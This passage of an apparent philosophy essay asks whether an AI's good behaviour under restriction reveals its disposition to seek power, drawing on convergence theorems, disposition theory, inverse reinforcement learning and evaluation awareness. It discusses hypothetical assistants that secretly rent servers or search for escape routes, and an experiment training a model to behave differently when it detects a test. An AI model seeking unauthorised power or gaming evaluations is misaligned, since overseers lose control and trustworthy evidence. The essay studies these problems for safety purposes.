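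One can apply the same idea to restraint, although the examples given for it mostly concern actions. Suppose the three agents in the table have a 0.6 chance of success, so all of them behave well. If failure brought no loss, seeking power would be worth 3.6 to the lax agent and 2.4 to the ambitious one, compared with 2 for behaving well, so both would try. It would be worth only 0.6 to the scrupulous agent, which would still hold back. Avoiding the loss was therefore a sufficient reason for the first two to behave well, but not for the scrupulous one. It may still have been part of the scrupulous agent's reason, since that agent would also hold back if its inhibition were removed and the risk remained.

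### Restating the claim

It is therefore too vague to say that a policy lacks instrumental incentives. An incentive depends on the situation and a goal, and a policy may or may not respond to it. A policy could leave extra servers alone even though they would improve its work, because it gives more weight to staying within its permissions. That policy still faces an incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense. The acquisitive policy on the sealed machine has no such incentive, but only because it cannot get any extra servers.

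A developer who wants to support the disposition claim should say roughly that, across a stated range of situations where unauthorised power is available and would help with the task, the policy does not act to get it. The power must be both available and useful, because otherwise a policy could satisfy the claim simply because its surroundings contained nothing worth taking. Experimenters can vary whether a shortcut is useful to see whether a policy's behaviour follows the benefit.

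The restated claim also allows for different explanations of the policy's restraint. The policy may have no aims beyond the current task, so extra servers next week are worth nothing to it. Carlsmith gives a short time horizon as one reason the usual argument for power-seeking can fail, since an agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to obtain more computing power and use it. Or the policy may have longer-term aims but a strong inhibition against seeking power. Either explanation would make the claim true over some range, but a longer task could undermine the first without affecting the second.

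### How many goals favour more options

If a developer knows little about a policy's aims, it might help to know how many possible aims would favour seeking power. Turner and colleagues, who devised the POWER measure, proved a theorem about this, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified version. Suppose one action leads to a branch of the environment with certain options, another leads to a branch with matching options and some extra ones, and the agent can reach each branch only through that action. Then most aims favour the larger branch, or at least do not favour the smaller one.

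"Most" has a technical meaning in this theorem. For any set of beliefs about which goals the agent might have, of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many make the larger branch more likely to be optimal as make the smaller one more likely.

Suppose an agent cares only about which end state it reaches, and must choose between shutdown, which is one end state, and a branch from which it can reach any of three others. If the values of the end states are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so 3/4 of goals favour the larger branch. Counting rearrangements gives the same answer, since 18 of the 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the end states put the 4 in the larger branch. If the company removes two of the three options in that branch, only 1/2 of goals favour avoiding shutdown.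 The same numbers appeared in the POWER example, but here they are shares of goals rather than POWER scores.

Removing options therefore reduces the share of goals for which avoiding shutdown is best, but it does not change the goal of the policy in use. If the company removed two outcomes and one of them was the best outcome under that policy's goal, the policy may now accept shutdown, but it may resist again if that outcome becomes available.

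### From useful power to pursued power

The theorem concerns what would be optimal for different goals, but predicting what agents will do requires a further argument. Thorstad divides Bostrom's convergence thesis into *Goal Realization*, the claim that things such as money or power would help with a wide range of goals, and *Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare, and would not abandon these even for a great deal of money.

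This is a good objection to moving directly from the first claim to the second. Carlsmith's framework can accommodate it, because the bank robbery has a high chance of success but the inhibition against it is strong. Carlsmith also accepts that power can be useful to an agent without being worth seeking overall. But an AI's inhibitions might be weak, and the objection does not show otherwise.

Thorstad argues mainly against a stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, which says that many agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that systems would need to be extremely misaligned to do this, and that examples of training gone wrong mostly involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect every living person with tumours to speed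 up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the objection to the plan, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do if it had the means and a task that rewarded using them. The disposition claim also covers much smaller acts. An assistant that secretly rents two servers has sought power without disempowering anyone, so even a sound argument against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would not settle whether an assistant would do this.

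Thorstad objects to the theorem itself because an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could swap the values he assigns to these acts, but that does not mean he might easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. If training reliably gives agents certain values, we may learn little about trained agents by counting all possible values. Turner and colleagues' original model does not include training, though later work extends the theorems to trained agents.

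Thorstad also questions how much the number of end states matters. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. Suppose that the shutdown branch in the example with four end states had ten such end states instead of one. By the same arithmetic, 10/13 of goals would favour entering it. If agents really would go there, designers could easily make them harmless. But a sophisticated agent might see that the ten states are nearly the same and value them alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

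Dreamland is a serious problem for treating the fractions as probabilities. It is less of a problem for the informal argument about resources, because money and computing time allow outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, while ten ways of counting sheep mostly do not. But this reply depends on an assumption about what agents value, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need so few assumptions.

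Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the convergence argument while assuming less about agents' goals. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are chosen at random, without favouring any outcome. In his simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position and something else as well, counting outcomes it can only make more or less likely. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the weaker one. If the more powerful position would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

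Real choices rarely have this form, because most ways of gaining power close off some other possibility. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and also predict what random agents will prefer. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other three. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible should choose the first option, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having should choose the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. So no ranking of the two options by power predicts which one an agent will choose, unless we also know whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

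This limits what one can predict about an assistant that could gain a few permissions but would have to give something up to get them. The prediction gets stronger as the available power gets closer to the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents of the kind he considers would find such power tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or getting it meant sacrificing a great deal. He thinks the convergence argument may be of relatively little use for prediction in a world where many agents hold power and none could hope to dominate the rest.

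Tarsney also considers agents that are intrinsically averse to seeking power, as Thorstad is to robbing banks, and whose aversion could outweigh any benefit. He replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it, so random agents might still seek power more often than not. This is reasonable for random agents, but developers choose how real ones are trained and may try to produce this aversion. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and says they might have values that disincline them to seek power. We would need facts about a particular policy, which the convergence argument does not provide, to know whether it has such values and whether they would hold if it could gain far more than it can now.

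## What a policy would do with more room

A policy's *disposition* is what it would do across a stated range of circumstances, including ones it has never encountered. Whether it would still hold back from seeking power if it had much more opportunity is a question about its disposition. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for something to have a disposition. They usually discuss objects such as glasses and wires, so applying their distinctions to AI goes beyond what they argued, but the distinctions help explain how a system can behave well without being disposed to.

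### Masks and finks

The traditional account of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis. Lewis, who rejects it in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), states it roughly as follows: something is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if someone struck it.

Johnston (1992) and Bird (1998) raised one objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) summarises. A glass in protective packing would not break if struck, but it still seems fragile. Johnston calls the packing a *mask*, and Bird calls such things *antidotes*. In Bird's example, which *Teleological Dispositions* retells, a person swallows poison and survives by taking an antidote, although the poison is still disposed to kill.

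Sealing the assistant's machine does not change the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A confined policy may therefore still be disposed to seek power, just as the packed glass is still fragile.

A glass may also survive because it is locked in a cupboard where nobody strikes it, and an assistant that never notices an opportunity is like that glass. If the assistant instead tries to rent a server and a filter blocks the request, the filter masks its disposition to gain power. But the request is itself an attempt, so the assistant has still shown a disposition to seek power. To mask that disposition, something must intervene between the opportunity and the attempt, such as a time limit that ends the task before the assistant can act on its plan.

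In 1994 Martin described a different kind of counterexample, the *fink*, which changes the disposition itself when the stimulus arrives. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. He has not done anything to the glass yet, so it is exactly like the others from the same production line and just as fragile, but it would not break if struck.

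A monitor could work in the same way. Suppose the assistant has a network connection, and the monitor replaces the assistant's weights with those of a milder model at the first sign of an unauthorised purchase. The purchase never goes through, but the assistant was disposed to make it until the monitor intervened. If the monitor were switched off, nothing else would prevent the purchase.

A fink has to remove a disposition before the response is complete. To the objection that the disposition would show itself first, Lewis replies that some responses take time. A circuit-breaker can cut off a live wire after current starts to flow but before there has been enough to electrocute anyone. Similarly, the monitor can stop a purchase that takes several steps, though probably not one that takes a single command.

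Lewis repairs the analysis by adding a condition. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, an object is disposed to give a response if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the object kept the property for long enough. For a policy, the weights are the natural candidate for this property. We can then ask what the assistant would do if the purchase became possible and the monitor did not change the assistant's weights.

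This deals with finks but not with masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. Lewis answers by describing the stimulus more precisely, as being struck *without packing*. Choi and Gundersen use the same idea to defend the simple analysis, saying that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without packing.

Both sides of this dispute agree about what would happen without the packing, so a developer does not have to settle it. The developer still has to state the conditions, because "The assistant is not disposed to seek power" may be true if they include the seal and false if they do not. The disposition claim avoids this ambiguity by specifying a range of less restricted situations, *S*.

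Surroundings can also make a policy look worse than it is. Lewis imagines a person who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish breaks when struck, but not because it is fragile. Similarly, an employee might read the assistant's report on server prices and rent several servers in the assistant's name, so that the accounts show an acquisition the assistant did not seek.

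### A property of the policy or of the whole system

Lewis relies on the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are *extrinsic*, meaning they depend partly on an object's surroundings. Park disputes her definition and her examples, but the distinction is useful even if he is right. A key that can open a front door loses that power when the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself has not changed.

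The safety of a deployed AI system is similar. "This system will not gain unauthorised resources" is true of the acquisitive assistant on the sealed machine but may become false once the company copies its weights to the networked one. Whether the disposition claim is true does not depend on where the policy is running.

Developers can check their own statements about a model by asking whether each would still be true if someone copied the model to another machine. If not, the statement is at least partly about the first machine. It may still be true and important, but it cannot support a decision to move the model.

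Trained restraint is harder to classify because it is in the weights. Suppose a company trains an acquisitive model until it reliably leaves unauthorised resources alone. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give a reason to be cautious about saying that the model still has its old disposition and the training has only masked it. They are writing about what it means for a person to follow a rule, but they argue that we cannot simply treat an agent's contrary dispositions as masks when some of them are intrinsic to the agent and relatively permanent.

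Philosophers disagree about whether something can mask or remove its own disposition. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Choi's example of an object that has the microstructure of fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would destroy this microstructure if anyone struck the object. Choi says the object is not fragile, and the encyclopedia lists several critics of his view.

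The disposition claim is true as long as the restraint holds throughout *S*, even if traces of the earlier tendency remain in the weights. A single prompt in *S* that switches the restraint off is enough to make the claim false.

### How much more room the claim must cover

*S* could be as narrow as one additional permission or as wide as every situation imaginable. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky argues for something close to the wide end. He asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If its designers predict that it might then act destructively, they should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such power.

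Yudkowsky compares this to a rocket whose software would crash during a certain alignment of four planets. Even if the alignment were a hundred years away, NASA's engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly and might fail in other ways too. Similarly, if an AI is safe only because it lacks some knowledge or option, its safety depends on its designers' guesses about what it can't learn or do. Yudkowsky thinks that these guesses are unreliable for advanced agents and that safety should not depend on them.

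An AI can pass the test without knowing how to use unlimited power well, as long as it notices that something strange has happened and suspends itself. Yudkowsky suggests designing agents to pause whenever they gain a capability that their programmers have not approved. He also accepts physical barriers as a second line of defence, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case an agent designed not to seek outside contact starts seeking it.

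Carlsmith rejects the test as a definition of alignment. He doubts that there is a single correct answer to what an all-powerful version of a given agent, such as his mother's dog, would do. He thinks it makes more sense to ask how a particular way of improving a system, such as a certain kind of retraining, would change its behaviour.

Carlsmith's standard of full PS-alignment covers every physically possible input, while his standard of practical PS-alignment covers only the inputs the system will in fact receive. Even the full standard excludes direct changes to the weights, just as a soldier can count as loyal without staying loyal through every kind of brain surgery. Carlsmith says practical PS-alignment is what ultimately matters.

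The two positions are closer than they seem. Carlsmith calls it a red flag if a system would seize power in some physically possible circumstance, and he says a fully aligned system could still respond to unfamiliar inputs with a controlled shutdown. But he expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, especially when developers find systems by training and do not directly control their objectives. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would not simply write different code, but a developer who has trained a model may have no such code to rewrite.

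Practical PS-alignment is difficult to rely on because someone has to predict the inputs. Suppose a policy seeks power on one input in a million, chosen at random, and the company gives it 1,000 tasks a day with one input each. It has about a 31% chance of meeting at least one such input in a year, so it would probably be practically PS-aligned for that year. If the company runs ten copies at the same rate, the chance rises to about 97%. The same policy's practical alignment therefore depends on how widely the company uses it. At a large enough scale, rare failures matter almost as much as they do under Carlsmith's stricter standard.

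A policy can also fail the omnipotence test for a reason that may never matter. If the scrupulous agent in the earlier numerical example were omnipotent, its inhibitions would no longer restrain it, because it could obtain the result directly, without lying to anyone or breaking into anything. Yudkowsky would count this predicted failure as a bug. But if every real route to power involves something the agent refuses to do, it would never seek power in practice. The test is still useful because it shows that the agent's restraint depends on which routes are available.

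The hardest case for a purely practical standard is an assistant that searches for a way off the sealed machine during every task and never finds one. The company suffers no loss, and the logs may contain nothing unusual if the search happens entirely inside the model. Yudkowsky says that such a search is already a design flaw, even if the designers strongly expect it to fail. This seems right, because the assistant would act as soon as the search succeeded. An assistant that notices a way out and rejects it is different, because it has considered power without seeking it.

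For most decisions, *S* should include the situations that a new permission would create and those that could follow from them, but it does not need to include omnipotence. A network connection might let the assistant rent a server, which could give it more running time and access to other accounts. A claim that covered only the connection would leave out what the assistant might do with the server. *S* should also include failures of the remaining barriers, with less likely failures included when the possible harm is greater. Carlsmith observes that a bridge does not have to withstand a nuclear attack, but that a laboratory storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone should.

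### When more room changes the policy

The disposition claim holds the policy fixed while the situation varies. Someone may object that this is artificial, because having more opportunity can change the agent. In Carlsmith's example, Bob becomes more likely to consider plans that involve hacking into bank accounts once he learns how. Carlsmith notes that developers may need to control how far a system's inputs improve its abilities. Such control is easier if the system's weights stay fixed, but people also want systems that remember earlier events and learn as they work.

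If the weights stay fixed, memory and new information change what the policy observes but not the policy itself. An assistant that reads Monday's notes on Tuesday has a different input, but it uses the same rule to turn that input into action. Even so, *S* has to contain whole histories and not just isolated requests, because a policy might ignore an unused account on the first day and take it over after a month of reading about the company's security.

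Under Carlsmith's full standard, a system was never fully PS-aligned if some physically possible input improves its abilities and it then seeks power because of a problem with its objectives. Carlsmith also points out that a short time horizon is less reassuring if an agent can do more in the same time. Faster tools could therefore weaken a system's restraint if it had held back because its tasks were too short for extra resources to help.

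Further training is different because it changes the weights. If the company retrains the assistant every month on its recent work, the network connection may give it new experiences, and training on those may produce an acquisitive policy. Martin's original example of a fink, which fits this case well, is a device attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is not disposed to conduct, since it lacks the necessary property until the device acts, but anyone who touches it may still get a shock.

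A developer could therefore be right that the present policy is mild and still be wrong to connect the network. If retraining is scheduled, the developer also needs a claim about what training would produce from the experiences that the connection makes possible. The same applies if the assistant updates its own weights while it works, though in that case the developer could instead attribute the disposition to the policy and the learning rule together. Either choice is reasonable, as long as the claim covers the system people will be using after several months.

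### One model and many prompts

Another objection is that a language model may have no single disposition. It may be cautious under one prompt and reckless under another, and it can play either character on request.

Variation of this kind does not by itself rule out a disposition. Philosophers recognise *multi-track* dispositions, which involve different responses to different stimuli. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. A model's disposition could likewise be a pattern of responses to different prompts. The disposition claim can allow for this, because prompts are among the things the policy observes, and *S* can specify which ones it covers.

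Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions fits this variation better than the simple analysis does. They hold that something is disposed to give a response in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases that meet those conditions. One glass can then be more fragile than another because it would break in more of those cases. But it is hard to decide which cases to count and how much weight to give each, and a developer choosing test prompts has the same problem.

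Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a formal way to measure such tendencies, which they call *propensities*. They start from a standard model of ability tests, in which higher ability always makes success more likely. But an AI can have too much or too little of a propensity. An assistant that never uses computing time, even with permission, will fail at some tasks, while one that takes it without permission has too strong a propensity to use it.

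Each question in their model therefore has an ideal band, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. If *θ* is the model's propensity, its chance of success is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The number *a* determines how sharply the chance falls near the limits, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make *a* larger for narrow bands, which keeps the chance at the limits near one half. For a band from −2 to 4 and a basic sharpness of 1, the chance of success is 1 at *θ* = 1, about 0.52 at *θ* = 4 and about 0.20 at *θ* = 5.

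They illustrate the band with a model that prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. The researchers estimate how strong a model's preference is by finding the value of *θ* that best fits its right and wrong answers over many such questions.

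The researchers measured four propensities in twelve language models: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to answer questions without knowing enough. None of these is power-seeking. Each test had about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect a model's leanings rather than a lack of ability. The researchers tested each model with no system prompt (standing instructions) and with seven system prompts that ranged from a strong bias in one direction to a strong bias in the other.

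Without a system prompt, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which means it strongly favoured risk, while Nemo scored −0.05. Most models followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more between the bias a prompt requested and the propensity the researchers measured. But the correlation was only 0.12 for Nemo on introversion, and Llama 3.2's tendency to answer without enough knowledge stayed below zero even when prompts encouraged it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that this could reflect either resistance or an inability to follow the prompts.

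These results partly answer the objection. A model may have no single value of *θ*, but it can have a typical value without a system prompt, and that value can change in a measurable way as the prompt varies. A developer could use both to describe the model's disposition over a stated range of prompts. The high correlations also suggest that the value without a system prompt may be a poor guide to what the model will do when a user steers it toward different behavior.

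Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help to predict success on other tasks. They trained classifiers on ratings of the abilities each question demanded, then added ratings of the propensities it demanded. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. On types of test the classifiers had not seen, adding the propensity ratings raised the average score by 0.019 and helped for ten of the twelve models. On types they had seen, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. This is modest evidence that propensities matter beyond the questions designed to measure them. It is less direct evidence that a model's own score carries over from one setting to another, because the classifiers used ratings of the questions.

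Even an accurate score would not establish the disposition claim, because that claim covers every situation in *S*. A model with a low average propensity might still seek power under a few rare prompts, and a single value of *θ* cannot show whether it would. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in longer tasks where a model acts on its own, but they leave those tasks to future work. Estimating how often a model seeks power in such tasks requires tests that give it an opportunity to gain power.

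A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides rating guides and questions for 28 propensities, including two that concern power. Romero, Li and colleagues define the need for power as a tendency to seek personal impact or control. The other propensity, power as a value, is the tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. Both come from human psychology, and the researchers say it remains to be shown whether the difference holds for artificial agents.

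The initial check tested the questions and did not estimate any AI system's propensities. A language model wrote each question to match an intended band on a scale from −3 to 3, and another model estimated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of the 8,374 questions, and for 83.2% both limits of the estimated band were within one level of the intended limits. Even with better agreement, a high score on the need for power would not necessarily indicate power-seeking in the sense of the disposition claim, because a model might like being in control and still never take more control than its operators had authorised.

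## Why restraint under restriction does not reveal the disposition

### A room with a locked door

Imagine an agent in a world of two rooms. The front room has a desk where the agent does its task. The back room holds computers that the agent's operators have not authorised it to use. The agent knows that the door between the rooms is locked. Each hour, it either stays where it is or moves one step. The first step takes it from the desk to the doorway, and the second takes it into the back room if the door is open.

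Suppose two agents each work at a desk near a locked back room. The mild agent cares only about the task, so it gets 1 point for an hour at the desk and nothing for an hour anywhere else. The acquisitive agent also gets 1 point for an hour at the desk, but it would get 3 for an hour in the back room. While the door is locked, either agent would lose points by leaving the desk, so both stay. If someone unlocks the door, the mild agent stays at the desk and the acquisitive agent goes into the back room.

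Suppose we see an agent at the desk and want to know which kind it is. Bayes' rule tells us how a record of its behaviour should change the odds:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | acquisitive) / P(record | mild)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Both agents are certain to stay at the desk, so the ratio is 1 however many days we observe. If we initially thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was acquisitive, we should still think so after a thousand days of good behaviour.

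The ratio is exactly 1 only because both agents know the door is locked and so never try it. If instead half of all acquisitive agents were clumsy and tried the handle on 1% of days, while the other half were patient and never tried it, a clean record would be some evidence. A clumsy agent has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going a thousand days without touching the handle, so a clean record of that length practically rules out a clumsy agent. The chance that the agent is acquisitive then falls from 10% to about 5.3%. A longer record would barely lower it further, because patient acquisitive agents behave the same as agents that aren't acquisitive.

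We could learn more from a single day with the door open. If an acquisitive agent of either kind would go through an open door on 90% of days, then seeing the agent stay at the desk for one day with the door open lowers the probability that it is acquisitive from the original 10% to about 1.1%.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

The locked room is a small example of a failure of *identifiability*, in which even unlimited observations of the available kind could not single out one hypothesis among its rivals. Researchers have studied this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that there are usually many.

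Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition. A policy π is optimal for the rewards *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount rate, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P_π* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and *P_a* contains them for an agent that always takes action *a*. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the policy would collect from there. The condition therefore holds when the policy's action in every state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

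Let *r* be the value of an hour in the back room, and let γ be 0.9. While the door is locked, the agent cannot get to the back room from the desk or the doorway, so what it does in the places it can reach is consistent with any value of *r*. Once the door is open, staying at the desk forever is worth 10 points. Going through is worth 9*r*, because the agent earns nothing during the hour in the doorway. An optimal agent that stays must therefore have an *r* of at most 10/9, or about 1.11, which rules out the acquisitive agent's value of 3.

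Ng and Russell suggested heuristics for choosing among the rewards that fit. The standard one, as Amin and Singh describe it, favours rewards that make the observed actions look much better than the alternatives, and penalises nonzero rewards. Applied to the places the agent visits in the locked room, it would set *r* to zero, since any other value would incur the penalty without helping to explain the agent's behaviour. The penalty alone would then lead us to conclude that the agent was mild.

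More data of the same kind would not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. A lemma in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for some kinds of training data, two reward functions can be indistinguishable in the training environment yet differ by any amount wherever an action has different consequences in a new environment. For example, turning a door handle has different consequences when the door is locked and when it is unlocked.

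Deliberately changing the environment can help, however. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that better experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. Behaviour doesn't show whether an agent counts its rewards in dollars or cents, but this hardly matters. A more important problem is that agents with different preferences may behave the same way in one environment. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y*, which is on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

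Experimenters who can rearrange the environment however they like can measure how much an agent values each of a thousand states in about 30 experiments, with each value accurate to roughly one part in a thousand. They need so few because each experiment can test many states at once. They first have the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and they find the worst state the same way. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until they have located the state's value.

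This is the most encouraging result in this literature for learning an agent's disposition from its behaviour, but it assumes a lot. The agent must act optimally in every experiment and have the same rewards in all of them. Experimenters who are restricted to certain environments can learn only what those environments reveal, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. If every permitted layout keeps the back room locked, the experimenters can move all the other walls and still learn nothing about *r*. The agent must also act as if nothing exists outside each experiment. An agent that expects to leave the laboratory might choose whatever makes the experimenters likely to release it, and its choices would then be a poor guide to what it values.

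### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

People and AI systems do not always act optimally, which makes the inference harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. They wrote about AI systems that try to learn what humans want, but their argument applies to other agents too.

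"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. This holds because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. An agent that stays at its desk might love its task and plan well, or it might want the back room more than anything else and be bad at getting what it wants.

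Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not justify dismissing the second explanation as far-fetched, as we normally would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so an agent that pursues its goals sensibly is about as simple to describe as one that has the opposite goals and always does what serves them worst. Some absurd explanations, such as an agent with no preferences whose planner outputs the observed actions, are simpler than any sensible one. The argument is partly informal, since it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language and on the conjecture that sensible explanations are comparatively complex.

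This ambiguity, unlike the one in Amin and Singh's grid, may remain even when we watch the agent in more environments. An assistant that leaves an open account alone may have no interest in it, or it may have failed to notice what it could gain, like the sociopath in Carlsmith's example.

But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy perfectly. The disposition claim is about behaviour, so someone who knew what the assistant would do in every situation in *S* could judge it without knowing the assistant's goals. The company, however, has seen the policy only on the sealed machine. Knowing the policy's goals would be one way to predict what it would do elsewhere, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the company cannot infer those goals from behaviour without assuming something about how the policy plans.

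### Policies that respond to signs of a test

A test can give an AI the opportunity to seek power and still fail to reveal its disposition if the policy has *evaluation awareness*, which means that its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines these signs broadly as any cue that is statistically related to the test, such as the format of a prompt. The policy need not understand what a test is. It may have picked up an accidental habit, or it may behave well in tests because that serves some other aim, and the two can look the same during the test.

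Santos-Grueiro's Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the policy's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that can respond to cues related to the test.
- Two of the hypotheses about the policy predict the same behaviour in all the interactions the evaluator sees, but different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test limited to those interactions can tell the two hypotheses apart. If each action has the same probability under both hypotheses at every step of the test, then so does every possible set of results, and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

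The theorem relies most on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result. It shows that repeating the same test will not settle whether a particular model has a hidden second way of behaving, but it does not establish how likely that is.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. If *I* is the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). Complete certainty corresponds to an *I* of about 0.69. If *I* were only 0.02, the probabilities could differ by at most 0.2. This is a good reason to make tests resemble real use, but it does not make the year of logs from the sealed machine good evidence of how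 the assistant would behave under fewer restrictions. An assistant can usually see whether it has a network connection, so its observations distinguish the two situations almost perfectly.

He illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. The first agent avoids the lava everywhere. The second takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the first agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%.

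To show that a language model can behave in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. It learned to answer any request with the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. The labels stood in for two policies, so the experiment involved no harmful answers. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose the right label every time on requests it had not seen, when the system prompts were the ones used in training. An evaluator who always used the evaluation prompt would have seen only refusals.

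Santos-Grueiro then reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning. The model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither label. It was right for 458 of the 1,440 prompts meant to indicate an evaluation but for only 1 of the 1,440 meant to indicate deployment. When it gave a label, it almost always chose "refuse", possibly in part because the training data contained more evaluation examples than deployment ones. The model seems to have learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested.

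The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce a conditional policy when someone tries to make one, but it gives little reason to think a developer would produce one by accident. The results with reworded prompts also suggest that varied tests could expose a crude conditional policy, though a model that understood its situation better might be harder to catch.

### Situations that nobody can safely test

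Some of the most important interactions an evaluator could add to a test are too dangerous to include. This is the central problem of Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations*, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a genuine opportunity to go rogue successfully, where an "input" is the AI's whole situation, including its history and available actions. To check directly that an AI would reject such an opportunity, developers would have to give it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and if it took that chance, they might be unable to try again.

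Inputs can be dangerous in the laboratory and safe outside it. A training environment might contain a real way for a model to escape, while a closely supervised product might offer none. Not every situation in *S* is dangerous. A company could accept the risk of finding out whether its assistant would rent a server without permission, but not whether it would take over a bank's payment system. The company would have to infer what the assistant would do at the bank from its behavior in less serious cases.

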